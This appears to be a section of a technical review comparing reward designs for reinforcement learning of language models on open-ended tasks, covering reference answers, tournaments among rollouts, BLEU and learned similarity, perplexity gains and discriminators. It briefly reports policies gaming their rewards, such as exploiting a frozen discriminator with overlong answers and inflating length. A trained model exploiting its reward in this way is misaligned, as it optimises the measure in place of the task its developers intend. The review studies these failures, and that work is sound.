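A scalar reward model chose the best response, so Pairwise-RL still depends on pointwise scoring. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline after n = 30 to this dependence, because a reward model that chooses from more responses is more likely to pick one it overrates. If so, the peak would reflect the accuracy of that reward model, and a better one might support a larger n. The decline is only half a point and could be chance, whereas the rise from a single sample to the best of 30 is steady and five times as large.

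Surprisingly, the worst of five responses made a better reference than a single random response. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its more stable quality. A random response may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, so a win probability of 0.6 means different things on the two prompts, while the worst of five is consistently poor. They also estimated how much the reference's quality varied between prompts, and found that greater variation was associated with worse policies. This variation should matter less under GRPO, which compares rollouts only within a prompt.

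Research on evaluation also suggests avoiding very strong or very weak references. Leaderboards often rank language models by their win rates against one model's answers. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges make over 850,000 comparisons among 22 models to test how well each model served as the common opponent. Models in the middle of the field gave rankings closest to those from comparing every pair, with a rank correlation of up to 0.957. The strongest model, o3, was the worst choice, with a correlation of 0.818.

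o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts therefore revealed nothing about which of the others was better. Across all pairs of models, 45% of prompts produced different verdicts when o3 was the opponent, compared with 61% for the most informative opponent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues were ranking finished models, not training one, but a group of rollouts that all lose to the reference is uninformative for the same reason.

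### References that get harder

If a good reference is one that the policy beats about half the time, the reference has to improve along with the policy. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to long-form writing in *Writing-RL*. For each prompt, they collected one answer from the starting policy and one from each of four stronger models, then ranked the answers using grades from a fine-tuned judge. Training starts with the worst answer as the reference. When the policy beats it, the next answer in the ranking replaces it, independently for each prompt. The method never returns to a weaker reference, so one lucky win or mistaken verdict permanently raises the difficulty for that prompt.

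The judge, a commercial model called Qwen-Plus, gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It agreed with human judges on 75% of comparisons. Lei and colleagues always show the policy's text second, reasoning that LLM judges tend to favour the first text. Using only one order halves the number of judgements needed. In a Bradley–Terry model, a constant advantage for the first text has the same effect as a slightly stronger reference. But position bias that varies from pair to pair adds noise to the reward, and showing only one order leaves that noise in.

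Training against the references raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average over three writing benchmarks from 82.2 to 84.5, and an 8-billion-parameter policy's from 84.0 to 87.3. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate the references, which came from stronger models, produced almost no change (82.0 and 84.1). At that stage, the references were more useful as answers to compare against than as examples to imitate. Collecting them cost about $609 in model fees, and the judge cost about $54 per training run.

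A separate experiment compared the two rewards on the WritingBench benchmark, using the 7-billion-parameter policy. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 83.71. Training on pointwise grades raised this to 84.50, and training on comparisons with a fixed Qwen-Plus answer raised it to 86.98. The 2.48-point gap between the trained policies is about ten times the variation between repeated evaluations (±0.23 for the pairwise policy). But these evaluations were repeated on the same trained policies, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The pointwise judge also had no reference answer, so the gap could come from the pairwise format, the reference answer, or both.

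The results for different fixed references help to separate these explanations:

| Fixed reference | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answer | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer | 82.51 |

The policy's own answers worked as well as Qwen-Plus's, since a gap of 0.18 is within the evaluation noise. Lei and colleagues write that weak references let the reward saturate and halt progress, but using the policy's answers did no measurable harm here. The result also suggests that the lead over pointwise grading came from giving the judge an answer to compare with, rather than from the quality of a stronger model's writing.

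Training against the best available answer left the policy 1.2 points below where it had started, presumably because it almost never won against a reference that strong. The ascending schedule avoids this failure, but its advantage over simpler schemes is less certain. It averaged 84.49 across the three benchmarks, compared with 83.83 for training in two stages of difficulty and 83.41 for no schedule. Its lead over two-stage training is 0.66 points, while scores varied between evaluations by 0.37 points for the ascending schedule and 0.54 for the two-stage one.

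### Grades, rubrics and references with the same judge

A more closely matched comparison comes from Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two policies on the same 7,500 chat prompts with the same 235-billion-parameter judge and changed the form of the reward. In one version the judge graded each answer from 1 to 10, which researchers call a Likert score. In another it decided whether the answer beat one by GPT-4o. In a third it graded from 1 to 10 with the help of a rubric, a list of criteria that another model had written for that prompt. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of chat and writing:

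| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| Plain grade | 35.79 | 62.99 |
| Win or loss against a reference | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Grade with a rubric | 40.11 | 67.08 |

Comparison against the reference beat the plain grade by about four points for both policies, even though the judge saw each pair in only one order. Grading with the rubric did just as well, with the judge reading one answer at a time. Unlike the plain grade, the reference and the rubric both give the judge specific information about what a good answer to the prompt contains. The gain may therefore come mostly from that information and less from comparison, whereas the *Writing-RL* results suggest a different conclusion.

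The lead was also uneven. On WildBench, which compares a model's answers to real users' requests with GPT-4's, the reference-trained policies led the plain-grade ones by 10 to 12 points. They trailed by about one point on a creative writing test that scores each text on its own, and by about two on the older version of Arena Hard. The policies may partly have learned to do well on tests that resemble the training reward. But the Arena Hard result doesn't fit that explanation, because Arena Hard also compares answers with those of a fixed opponent.

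Neither experiment includes a judge that sees a reference but still gives a grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines such a reward, called Reference-Likert, in which the judge compares a response with a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model and grades the response from 1 to 10. Adding this reward to the experiment by Huang and colleagues would help show whether the gain comes from seeing the reference or from having to name a winner.

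### References as an aid to the judge

A reference answer can also help a judge choose between two other answers by showing what a good one looks like. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks where no program can check the answer. Eleven language models judged pairs from five human-labelled datasets, with and without a reference answer by GPT-4o. With the reference, their average agreement with the human labels rose from 73.7% to 79.1%.

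Instructions on how to use the reference made a large difference. The new prompt told the judge to check facts against the reference and to mark down material that went beyond it. Two earlier prompts that included the same kind of reference but gave less guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only 0.3 points from 85.6%. When the judges wrote their own references, average accuracy was 73.3%, no better than without a reference. This suggests that a reference helps mainly by supplying knowledge that the judge lacks. Judges at the level of GPT-4o need even better references, and Shi and colleagues found that references edited by people improved such judges on a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

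They then used the references in training. Two policies first learned to imitate answers by DeepSeek-V3, which cost about $40 for 60,000 prompts. Each policy next wrote five answers to every prompt and judged all ten pairs itself with the DeepSeek answer in view, and DPO trained it on the best and worst of the five. The last three rows of the table start from the imitation stage and differ only in who judged the answers. Both columns give win rates against GPT-4 answers on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions:

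| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 48.8 |
| Own judgement, no reference | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| Own judgement with a reference | 73.1 | 70.0 |
| A trained reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 66.8 |

Small models that judged their own answers against references did about as well as a trained reward model of similar size, without the preference labels a reward model needs. Results were similar on Arena Hard, where the reference added 4.9 and 2.3 points. References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini still helped the Llama policy, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena Hard. The gains were largest on programming and mathematics. On creative tasks they were considerable for the Llama policy but smaller for the Qwen policy. A single model answer is presumably a poorer guide when many different answers would be good.

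### Several references at once

Comparing a response with a single reference gives a graded reward only if the judge's probabilities are graded. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RRC* that they often aren't when the judge reasons in writing. Once the judge has written that response A is better, the probability of the verdict "A" is close to 1, whether A won narrowly or easily. A judge that skips the reasoning gives more graded probabilities, but these partly reflect its confidence rather than how much better one response is.

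One experiment compared a scalar reward model with a pairwise generative one, both trained from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same human-labelled pairs. The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses. But when its win probability against a single reference was used as the reward, most of that advantage disappeared from the trained policies. The reference was the current policy's own most likely answer, so it changed during training.

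One remedy is to ignore win probabilities and count wins. The judge compares each rollout with several stored answers from the reference policy, and the reward is proportional to the number it beats. With four references there are five possible rewards, so two rollouts that both beat the weakest reference can still get different rewards. Replacing win probabilities with ranking-based rewards, of which this is one form, raised AlpacaEval scores from 35.8% to 41.3%.

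*RankBuffer* (2026) extends the idea by sorting the references. The judge reads four answers to the prompt, ordered from worst to best, and places the new rollout among them in a single judgement. It then ranks rollouts placed in the same gap against one another. Good rollouts join the references during training, and by the last of four passes through the data they made up 82% of the top-ranked references.

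An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.3 on four open-ended benchmarks, against 53.4 for the best of five pointwise methods using the same judge. That judge also scored the benchmarks, so part of the lead may reflect its preferences. When the researchers showed the judge only labels in place of the text of the four reference answers, the AlpacaEval score fell from 82.8 to 51.9, far below the result for pointwise grading.

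Changing the number of references or updating them had less predictable effects, which depended on where the references came from. Starting with two, four or seven answers from a public dataset gave averages of 56.1, 57.3 and 56.4, while seven worked best when the answers came from the policy's own early outputs. Updating the references raised the score by 2.3 points when they came from the public dataset but lowered it by 1.2 when they came from the policy. A version that placed rollouts among the references but didn't rank those that fell in the same gap averaged 54.3, less than a point above the best pointwise method. Most of *RankBuffer*'s lead therefore came from comparing the policy's rollouts with one another.

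## The case for comparing a model's outputs with one another

A developer can also skip stored references and compare each rollout only with other rollouts for the same prompt. The outputs it is compared with then improve along with the policy, and nobody has to find references of the right strength.

### Why similar outputs are hard to grade

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that pointwise grading breaks down as training succeeds. Its policies are agents that use search tools to plan trips or write research reports. As such a policy improves, its rollouts for a prompt grow more alike, and an LLM judge that grades each one separately gives them all similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grades are also noisy, because they vary between gradings and depend partly on irrelevant features such as length. When Zhang and colleagues graded one prompt's rollouts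 repeatedly, the noise was about as large as the differences between the rollouts.

GRPO then magnifies the noise, because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose the judge makes the same four errors (−0.02, +0.01, 0 and +0.02) on a group from early in training and on one from late in training:

| Rollout | Early: true quality | Early: grade | Early: advantage | Late: true quality | Late: grade | Late: advantage |
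|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.51 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.48 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.90 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.22 | −1.34 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

With perfect grades, both groups would get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The errors hardly matter in the early group, but in the late group they cause training to discourage the best rollout and reinforce the worst, with updates as large as before.

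Comparing the rollouts helps with this problem only if the judge orders close pairs more accurately when it reads them side by side. If rewards depend only on rank, four rollouts always get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however similar they are, so a wrong ranking also produces a full-sized update. If grading errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, pointwise grading puts two rollouts that differ by 0.01 in the right order 64% of the time, and a pairwise judge has to beat that on the same pairs. Averaging four independent grades for each rollout would raise the pointwise figure to 76%, although averaging can't remove a steady bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

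Side-by-side judging does make judges more sensitive, but partly to differences that should not matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech on pairs of clips in which one clip was an altered copy of the other. All the pairwise judges preferred a copy that was 6 decibels louder, a preference that often did not show in pointwise scores. When the copy was padded instead, one judge's pointwise scores hardly changed, but it strongly rejected the padded version in direct comparison. *EvoRS* (2026) describes pairwise judging as often more stable than absolute scoring when outputs differ subtly, but also as more expensive and sensitive to the order of the outputs.

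### Which rollouts to compare

Comparing every pair of outputs takes a lot of computation when the group is large. Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators, still compares every pair. Writing-Zero instead picks one output at random and marks each of the others as better or worse than it.

Zhang and colleagues tested five schemes for comparing rollouts. In the one that uses the least compute, the judge compares a single rollout, the anchor, with each of the others. The policy produces the anchor by choosing the most likely word at each step, and samples the other rollouts more randomly. The comparisons show how far each rollout is above or below the anchor, but two rollouts that both beat it easily are hard to tell apart.

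Their preferred scheme, seeded elimination, uses the anchor only to set up a knockout tournament. The anchor comparisons give a provisional ranking, and the first round pairs the top rollout with the bottom one, the second with the second from the bottom, and so on. This keeps two strong rollouts from meeting early, when one of them would have to go out. Winners advance, and a rollout's final rank depends on how far it got, with its total score from all its comparisons breaking ties. The reward is

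r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

where N is the number of rollouts and the best has rank 0. GRPO then normalises these rewards as usual.

Swiss rounds, borrowed from chess, pair rollouts with the same record and eliminate none. Double elimination removes a rollout after two losses, and in this experiment it started from random pairings. The table lists the number of comparisons each scheme needs and the results of training with groups of eight. It includes the circle, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test but NVIDIA has used.

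| Scheme | Comparisons, 8 rollouts | Comparisons, 16 rollouts | Win rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Circle | 8 | 16 | – |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The win rates are against a stronger commercial model's answers to 250 trip-planning requests. The policy won 16.4% before reinforcement learning. Every scheme clearly improved it, but the order among them is uncertain because sampling error is around three points. Seeded elimination did about as well as all pairs with half the comparisons, and with 16 rollouts it needs only a quarter as many as all pairs. The judge read each pair in both orders, so each comparison took two calls. With 16 rollouts, seeded elimination takes 60 calls and all pairs takes 240.

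Group size had a larger effect than the choice of scheme. With seeded elimination, the win rate rose from 20.8% with two rollouts per prompt to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. *Think Before You Score* points out that this favours pointwise scoring, which allows larger groups for the same number of calls. The 60 calls used to rank 16 rollouts could instead grade 60 rollouts once, or the same 16 almost four times each.

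Tournaments can also slow training, because a full tournament can't start until the slowest rollout is finished. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) avoids the wait by comparing each rollout, as soon as it is complete, with the best, the worst and the median of those already finished. Raw win rates would be misleading here, because a win over the current best means more than a win over the current worst, so the method fits Bradley–Terry scores, which account for each opponent's strength. *AffectOmni* (2026) instead gives the judge the whole group in one call and has it compare the candidates before scoring them, but for eight long research reports the prompt would be very long.

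### ArenaRL's main results

Zhang and colleagues compared seeded elimination with ordinary GRPO, in which the same judge graded each rollout separately. They trained 8-billion-parameter policies that had already learned from example answers. Each group had 16 rollouts for trip planning and writing, and eight for research reports.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with pointwise grades | ArenaRL |
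|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports, share completed | 32% | 17% | 99% |
| Research reports, win rate when completed | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Writing, average score | 72.17 | 73.60 | 80.30 |

These gaps are very large, but comparison was not the only difference between the two rewards. ArenaRL's judge was given the whole rollout, including the agent's searches, while the GRPO judge was given only the final answer. In ArenaRL's instructions for trip planning, the searches count for 60% of a rollout's score and the answer for 40%. The evaluation also graded both the process and the answer, so ArenaRL's reward covered something that the evaluation measured and GRPO's reward left out.

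The results for research reports suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. ArenaRL led by an average of 42 points on the three criteria that concern the research process, and still led by 37 points on the four that concern the final report. But better searches also lead to better reports, and the GRPO policy completed only 17 of the 100 reports, so its win rates are very imprecise. The difference in what the judges read should matter less for writing, where public benchmarks grade each text on its own. ArenaRL's lead there was 6.7 points, which is probably a better guide to the value of comparison than the trip-planning result.

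The pointwise baseline also did unusually badly. It gained nothing on trip planning, while plain grades raised the chat and writing scores of Huang and colleagues' policies by 9 to 11 points. ArenaRL made about four judge calls per rollout, so a baseline that averaged four grades would have been a fairer comparison.

Qwen3-Max, the judge during training, was also one of the two evaluators for trip planning and research reports. The other evaluator came from a different developer, and the evaluators' verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time. Both facts make it less likely that the policy merely learned one judge's preferences, but the published win rates average the two evaluators, so a reader can't check whether Qwen3-Max gave the policy a higher win rate. The later *ArenaFlow* (2026) starts from the same tournament and divides the credit for a result more finely within each rollout.

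### Tournament-GRPO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. The policy wrote eight reports for each prompt, and the judge used a fixed list of five to seven criteria written by GPT-4o. The policy, judge, criteria, data and number of training steps were the same for every method, and the methods differed only in how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards.

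In their tournament, the judge reads two reports and names the winner, which gets a point and advances. A complete tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. The method shuffles the reports and repeats the tournament several times, then adds up each report's points and rescales the totals so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In another version, the judge reads four reports at a time and picks two, which takes only three calls per tournament. The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, after one and two passes through the training data:

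| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall grade | 8 | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| GRPO, a grade for each criterion | 40–56 | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO, a grade for each criterion | 40–56 | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament in pairs, 3 repeats | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Tournament in pairs, 4 repeats | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
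| Tournament in fours, 8 repeats | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The untrained policy scored 32.13. After one training pass, comparing all pairs was 3.5 points better than the best pointwise method. After two passes, a pointwise method called GDPO had caught up. GDPO normalises the grades for each criterion separately before combining them, so a criterion on which all the reports score nearly the same can still influence the result. This suggests that part of the weakness of pointwise rewards comes from how developers combine the grades rather than from grading each report on its own.

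Yang and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the grades. If magnified noise were the main problem with pointwise grades, removing the division should have helped. With a grade for each criterion, Dr. GRPO scored lower than GRPO after both passes (36.97 and 37.51). With one overall grade, it scored lower after the first pass but higher after the second (37.38 against 32.14). Without the division, closely bunched grades produce very small updates, which reduces the learning signal along with the noise.

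The tournaments' lead is less certain than their best scores suggest. Yang and colleagues tried ten versions, with one, two, three, four or eight repeats in pairs and in fours, and trained each only once. More repeats should make the ranking more reliable, but the scores follow no clear pattern. In pairs, three repeats scored best after one pass and worst after two, while in fours, eight repeats went from worst to best. The ten versions averaged 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, both only about one point above the scores from comparing all pairs. Most of the reported gains of 6.0 and 4.5 points come from choosing the best of the ten versions.

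It is also unclear why a tournament should beat comparing all pairs, which gives more information about the group for the same or slightly more calls. Position bias may be the reason, because the all-pairs method with 28 calls judges each pair in only one order, while the tournament reshuffles the reports in every round.

The main results come from the judge that also supplied the training reward. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model regrade the policies from the end of the first pass:

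| Reward | Training judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a grade for each criterion | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| Tournament in fours, 3 repeats | 42.60 | 38.71 |
| Tournament in fours, 4 repeats | 49.90 | 43.06 |

Yang and colleagues regraded four tournaments, all run in groups of four, and each scored higher than the all-pairs method under the new judge. The tournament with three repeats had scored lower than all-pairs under the training judge. The all-pairs method still scored higher than the pointwise methods. The pointwise method that scored best under the training judge scored worst of the trained policies under the new one, so the training judge had badly overrated it. Three further gradings gave nearly identical scores, which shows that the new judge is consistent but not that another training run would give the same result. They didn't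 regrade the policies from the second pass, when GDPO had drawn level.

The gaps were smaller on a test of professional health questions. The best pointwise method scored 50.55, comparing all pairs scored 51.69, and the tournaments scored between 51.05 and 52.54.

Yang and colleagues' figure of eight calls per prompt for pointwise grading is correct only if each report gets a single overall grade. Grading eight reports on five to seven separate criteria takes 40 to 56 calls, more than comparing all pairs, though each call is shorter because it covers one report and one criterion. Training took an average of 11 hours with the pointwise methods, 89 with all pairs and 60 with a single tournament, even though one tournament needs only seven calls. Each further tournament added only three to five hours, so most of the extra time doesn't come from the number of calls. Some of it may come from waiting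 for every report to be finished and from running the rounds one after another.

### A policy that judges its own outputs

The judge doesn't have to be a larger model. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter policy that compares its own answers. The policy writes four answers to each prompt and judges each of the six pairs twice in each order, making 24 judgements. An answer's reward depends on its win rate. The policy also learns to judge, earning +1 when the answer it picks has the higher overall win rate of the pair and −1 when it has the lower. This rewards consistency but can't correct an error that most of the verdicts share.

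On AlpacaEval, the win rate, corrected for length, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without training the judge, it was 54.5%. It was 54.0% when the judge saw each pair in only one order, because the judge came to favour the second answer. Ou and colleagues counted only comparisons between answers of similar length and gave larger rewards to shorter winners. Without these rules, the average summary grew from about 600 tokens to over 1,000 within a few training steps.

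An earlier method, in which the policy grades its own answers one at a time, reached 51.3%, slightly below the untrained model. But that method used DPO and didn't train the judge, so the 8.6-point gap doesn't measure the effect of comparison alone.

### Practice at NVIDIA

NVIDIA has trained two released models using comparisons between rollouts. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it first trained a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model, mostly on human preferences. Given two answers, the reward model reasons about them, scores the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

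The policy generated 16 answers per prompt. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, instead of comparing all pairs. Each answer was in two comparisons, shown first in one and second in the other. Its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores, before adjustments for length.

If both answers in a pair get the same score, the ranking breaks the tie:

first answer's score + (3.5 − ranking)

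second answer's score + (ranking − 3.5)

For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, the adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5. That gap is three points, compared with one point if the judge had scored them 5 and 4, so a tie-break can affect training more than an ordinary win.

When answers are compared in a circle, each answer's reward depends on its two neighbours. If the reward counted only wins, the second-best answer could get nothing from its comparison with the best, while a mediocre answer between two poor ones got full marks. Helpfulness scores reduce this problem, because a good answer can score 4 even when it loses. They also make the reward resemble a pointwise grade, given by a judge who can see another answer.

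For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA kept the same kind of judge and 16 answers per prompt but compared every pair of answers, citing the quality of the training signal. With 128 prompts per step, this raises the comparisons per step from 2,048 to 15,360. The RLHF stage lasted only about 30 steps, which made the extra computation more manageable.

NVIDIA reported no ablation for either model that compares the circle with all pairs, or pairwise rewards with a scalar reward model. The first Nemotron-Cascade used a scalar reward model, but comparing it with its successor doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise comparison, because the new judge was also three times as large and reasoned before scoring. The two models show that comparing rollouts is practical in a large training pipeline, even with 120 comparisons per prompt.

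### What a relative reward leaves out

When a judge compares all pairs in a group and always names a winner, the group's average win rate is exactly 0.5, whether the policy has improved, stalled or got worse. Yang and colleagues therefore use the reward curve only to check that the reward computation is working, and measure progress with a separate test. A developer who trains on comparisons between rollouts needs such a test, with a fixed standard, throughout training.

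When outputs are compared with one another, one ranks highest even if all of them are poor. If eight travel plans all exceed the user's budget, the best of them still gets the top reward, and training makes plans like it more likely. GRPO with pointwise grades has the same problem, since it subtracts the group's average. But the developer can at least see from low pointwise grades that the whole group failed, and discard it.

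Rewarding the best of a bad group can be useful early in training, because a policy has nothing to learn from if it is compared only with an opponent it can never beat. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that had not learned from example plans, and its score on one kind of travel request rose from 0% to 71% after 160 steps.

Late in training, the same property is a drawback. A tournament produces a winner and a loser even from eight nearly identical reports, so the updates don't shrink as the differences disappear. The loser may also be a decent answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, two rollouts proposed research methods for a study of sanitation in South Africa. The losing one was relevant and correctly formatted but less well organised, with some garbled phrases. Its tournament reward was 0, and the winner's was 1.

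## The case for rewarding closeness to reference texts

A developer who has good texts may not need anyone to judge which of two outputs is better. The people who wrote, published or selected those texts have shown what they prefer, and the reward can measure how close each rollout is to the texts. Closeness can mean shared wording or similar meaning. The reward can also depend on whether a rollout makes a human-written text easier to predict, or on how hard it is to tell the rollout apart from the references.

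### Shared words

BLEU, a standard measure in machine translation, counts how many of an output's word sequences also appear in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − reference length / output length) otherwise. With shares of 60%, 30%, 15% and 8%, the score is 0.22. If the output has 80 words and the reference has 100, the penalty lowers it to 0.17.

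*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU, a metric many researchers considered too crude for open-ended writing, on 889 pairs of chatbot answers from which real users had picked the better one. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76% to 78% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. A single reference from a strong model was enough for 72% agreement, but references from a very small model gave only 60.9%. Some of the agreement comes from matching facts and formatting. For example, a correct answer about the world's population in 2000 contained the same figure, 6.1, as the reference.

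They then trained policies with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using as the reward either BLEU against one stored answer or the score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The policies started from models with little or no training in following instructions. The table gives averages over four benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
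| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Using BLEU as the reward produced about 90% of the reward model's gain for the larger Qwen policy and 60% for the smaller one. Random rewards produced almost no gain for the larger policy and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement didn't come from GRPO alone. BLEU is also up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model's score.

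Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which policy had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator may have preferred the other policy's answers more often.

### Learned similarity

Two texts can mean the same thing in different words, and a learned measure can allow for this. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) describes a reward that uses a small language model to compare the meaning of an explanation with that of its reference. In the paper's evaluation with LLM judges, policies trained on this reward reached an Elo rating of 1554, against 1507 for policies trained on ROUGE. That gap corresponds to winning about 57% of direct comparisons.

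Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, went further and trained the measure on ratings. Their model, PrefBERT, has only 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the rollout together, turns them into a list of numbers h, and computes

reward = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned weights. The training data are about 19,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared error.

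*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the work by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives an example of what the ratings add. A prompt asked for a 66-word appeal to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One response used 688 words and misunderstood the request, while another made the appeal in 58 words. People rated the first 1 and the second 4. ROUGE gave them almost the same score (0.06 and 0.08), and a conventional reward model preferred the long one. PrefBERT gave them 0.45 and 0.82.

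Li, Chang and colleagues used each measure as the reward for two small policies. GPT-4 then graded the policies' answers from 1 to 5:

| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 3-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Imitating the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| ROUGE | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning, no ratings) | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
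| Conventional reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Word overlap made these policies worse, whereas it helped in *BLEUBERI*. A likely reason is that these policies could already write better answers than the references. The references came from Reddit, web documents and an older OpenAI model, and the policies had already learned to follow instructions. Imitating the references lowered both policies' grades even more than ROUGE did, which supports this explanation. Rewarding closeness to worse answers then lowers the quality of the policies' own. PrefBERT avoided this because it had learned from ratings which differences from a reference matter. But that makes it a small reward model that takes a reference as an extra input, so it is no longer an alternative to collecting judgements.

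### Making a real text more probable

A good chapter of a novel may share few phrases with the one its author wrote. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, therefore reward a plan for the chapter instead of comparing the texts. Their policy reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about them and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how well it can predict the author's real chapter with and without the plan:

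improvement = 100 × (1 − PPL(chapter given story and plan) / PPL(chapter given story))

PPL stands for perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among at each step. If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above that. The generous reward for small improvements helps early in training, when large ones are rare. Before training, the average plan made the real chapter slightly harder to predict.

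The policy trained on about 1,000 chapters from 22 recent novels. The frozen model then wrote new chapters from the policy's plans. People who work in creative writing had an estimated 76.5% chance of preferring these chapters to ones written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring them to ones written from an untrained model's plans. Each figure comes from only 20 comparisons, so the second could easily be due to chance. The improvement score had a correlation of 0.33 with people's choices, so it does predict their preferences, but weakly.

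Plans can also be too vague to be useful, for example when they note only that the chapter is interesting. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which uses the same task, makes the reward depend on a second, randomly chosen chapter as well, presumably so that a plan fitting any chapter gets a low reward.

### Discriminators

A discriminator is a model that learns to tell the policy's outputs from the references. The policy gets a high reward when its output scores like a reference. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used one to train small models on answers by GPT-5-Chat, the teacher. Their discriminator is a language model with a final layer that outputs one number, D, and its loss is

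loss = −log σ(D(reference) − D(rollout))

The discriminator D is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, with the reference always as the chosen answer. It is therefore a scalar reward model that learns from the rule "the reference beats the output" instead of from human choices. The reward for each rollout is D(rollout).

Training starts with a warm-up in which the policy imitates the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to recognise them. The policy then writes eight answers per prompt, GRPO updates it using the discriminator's scores, and the discriminator trains on the new answers. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning, but when Ye and colleagues froze it, the policy began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

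Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what an ideal discriminator learns:

D(y) = log(teacher's probability of y / policy's probability of y) + a constant for the prompt

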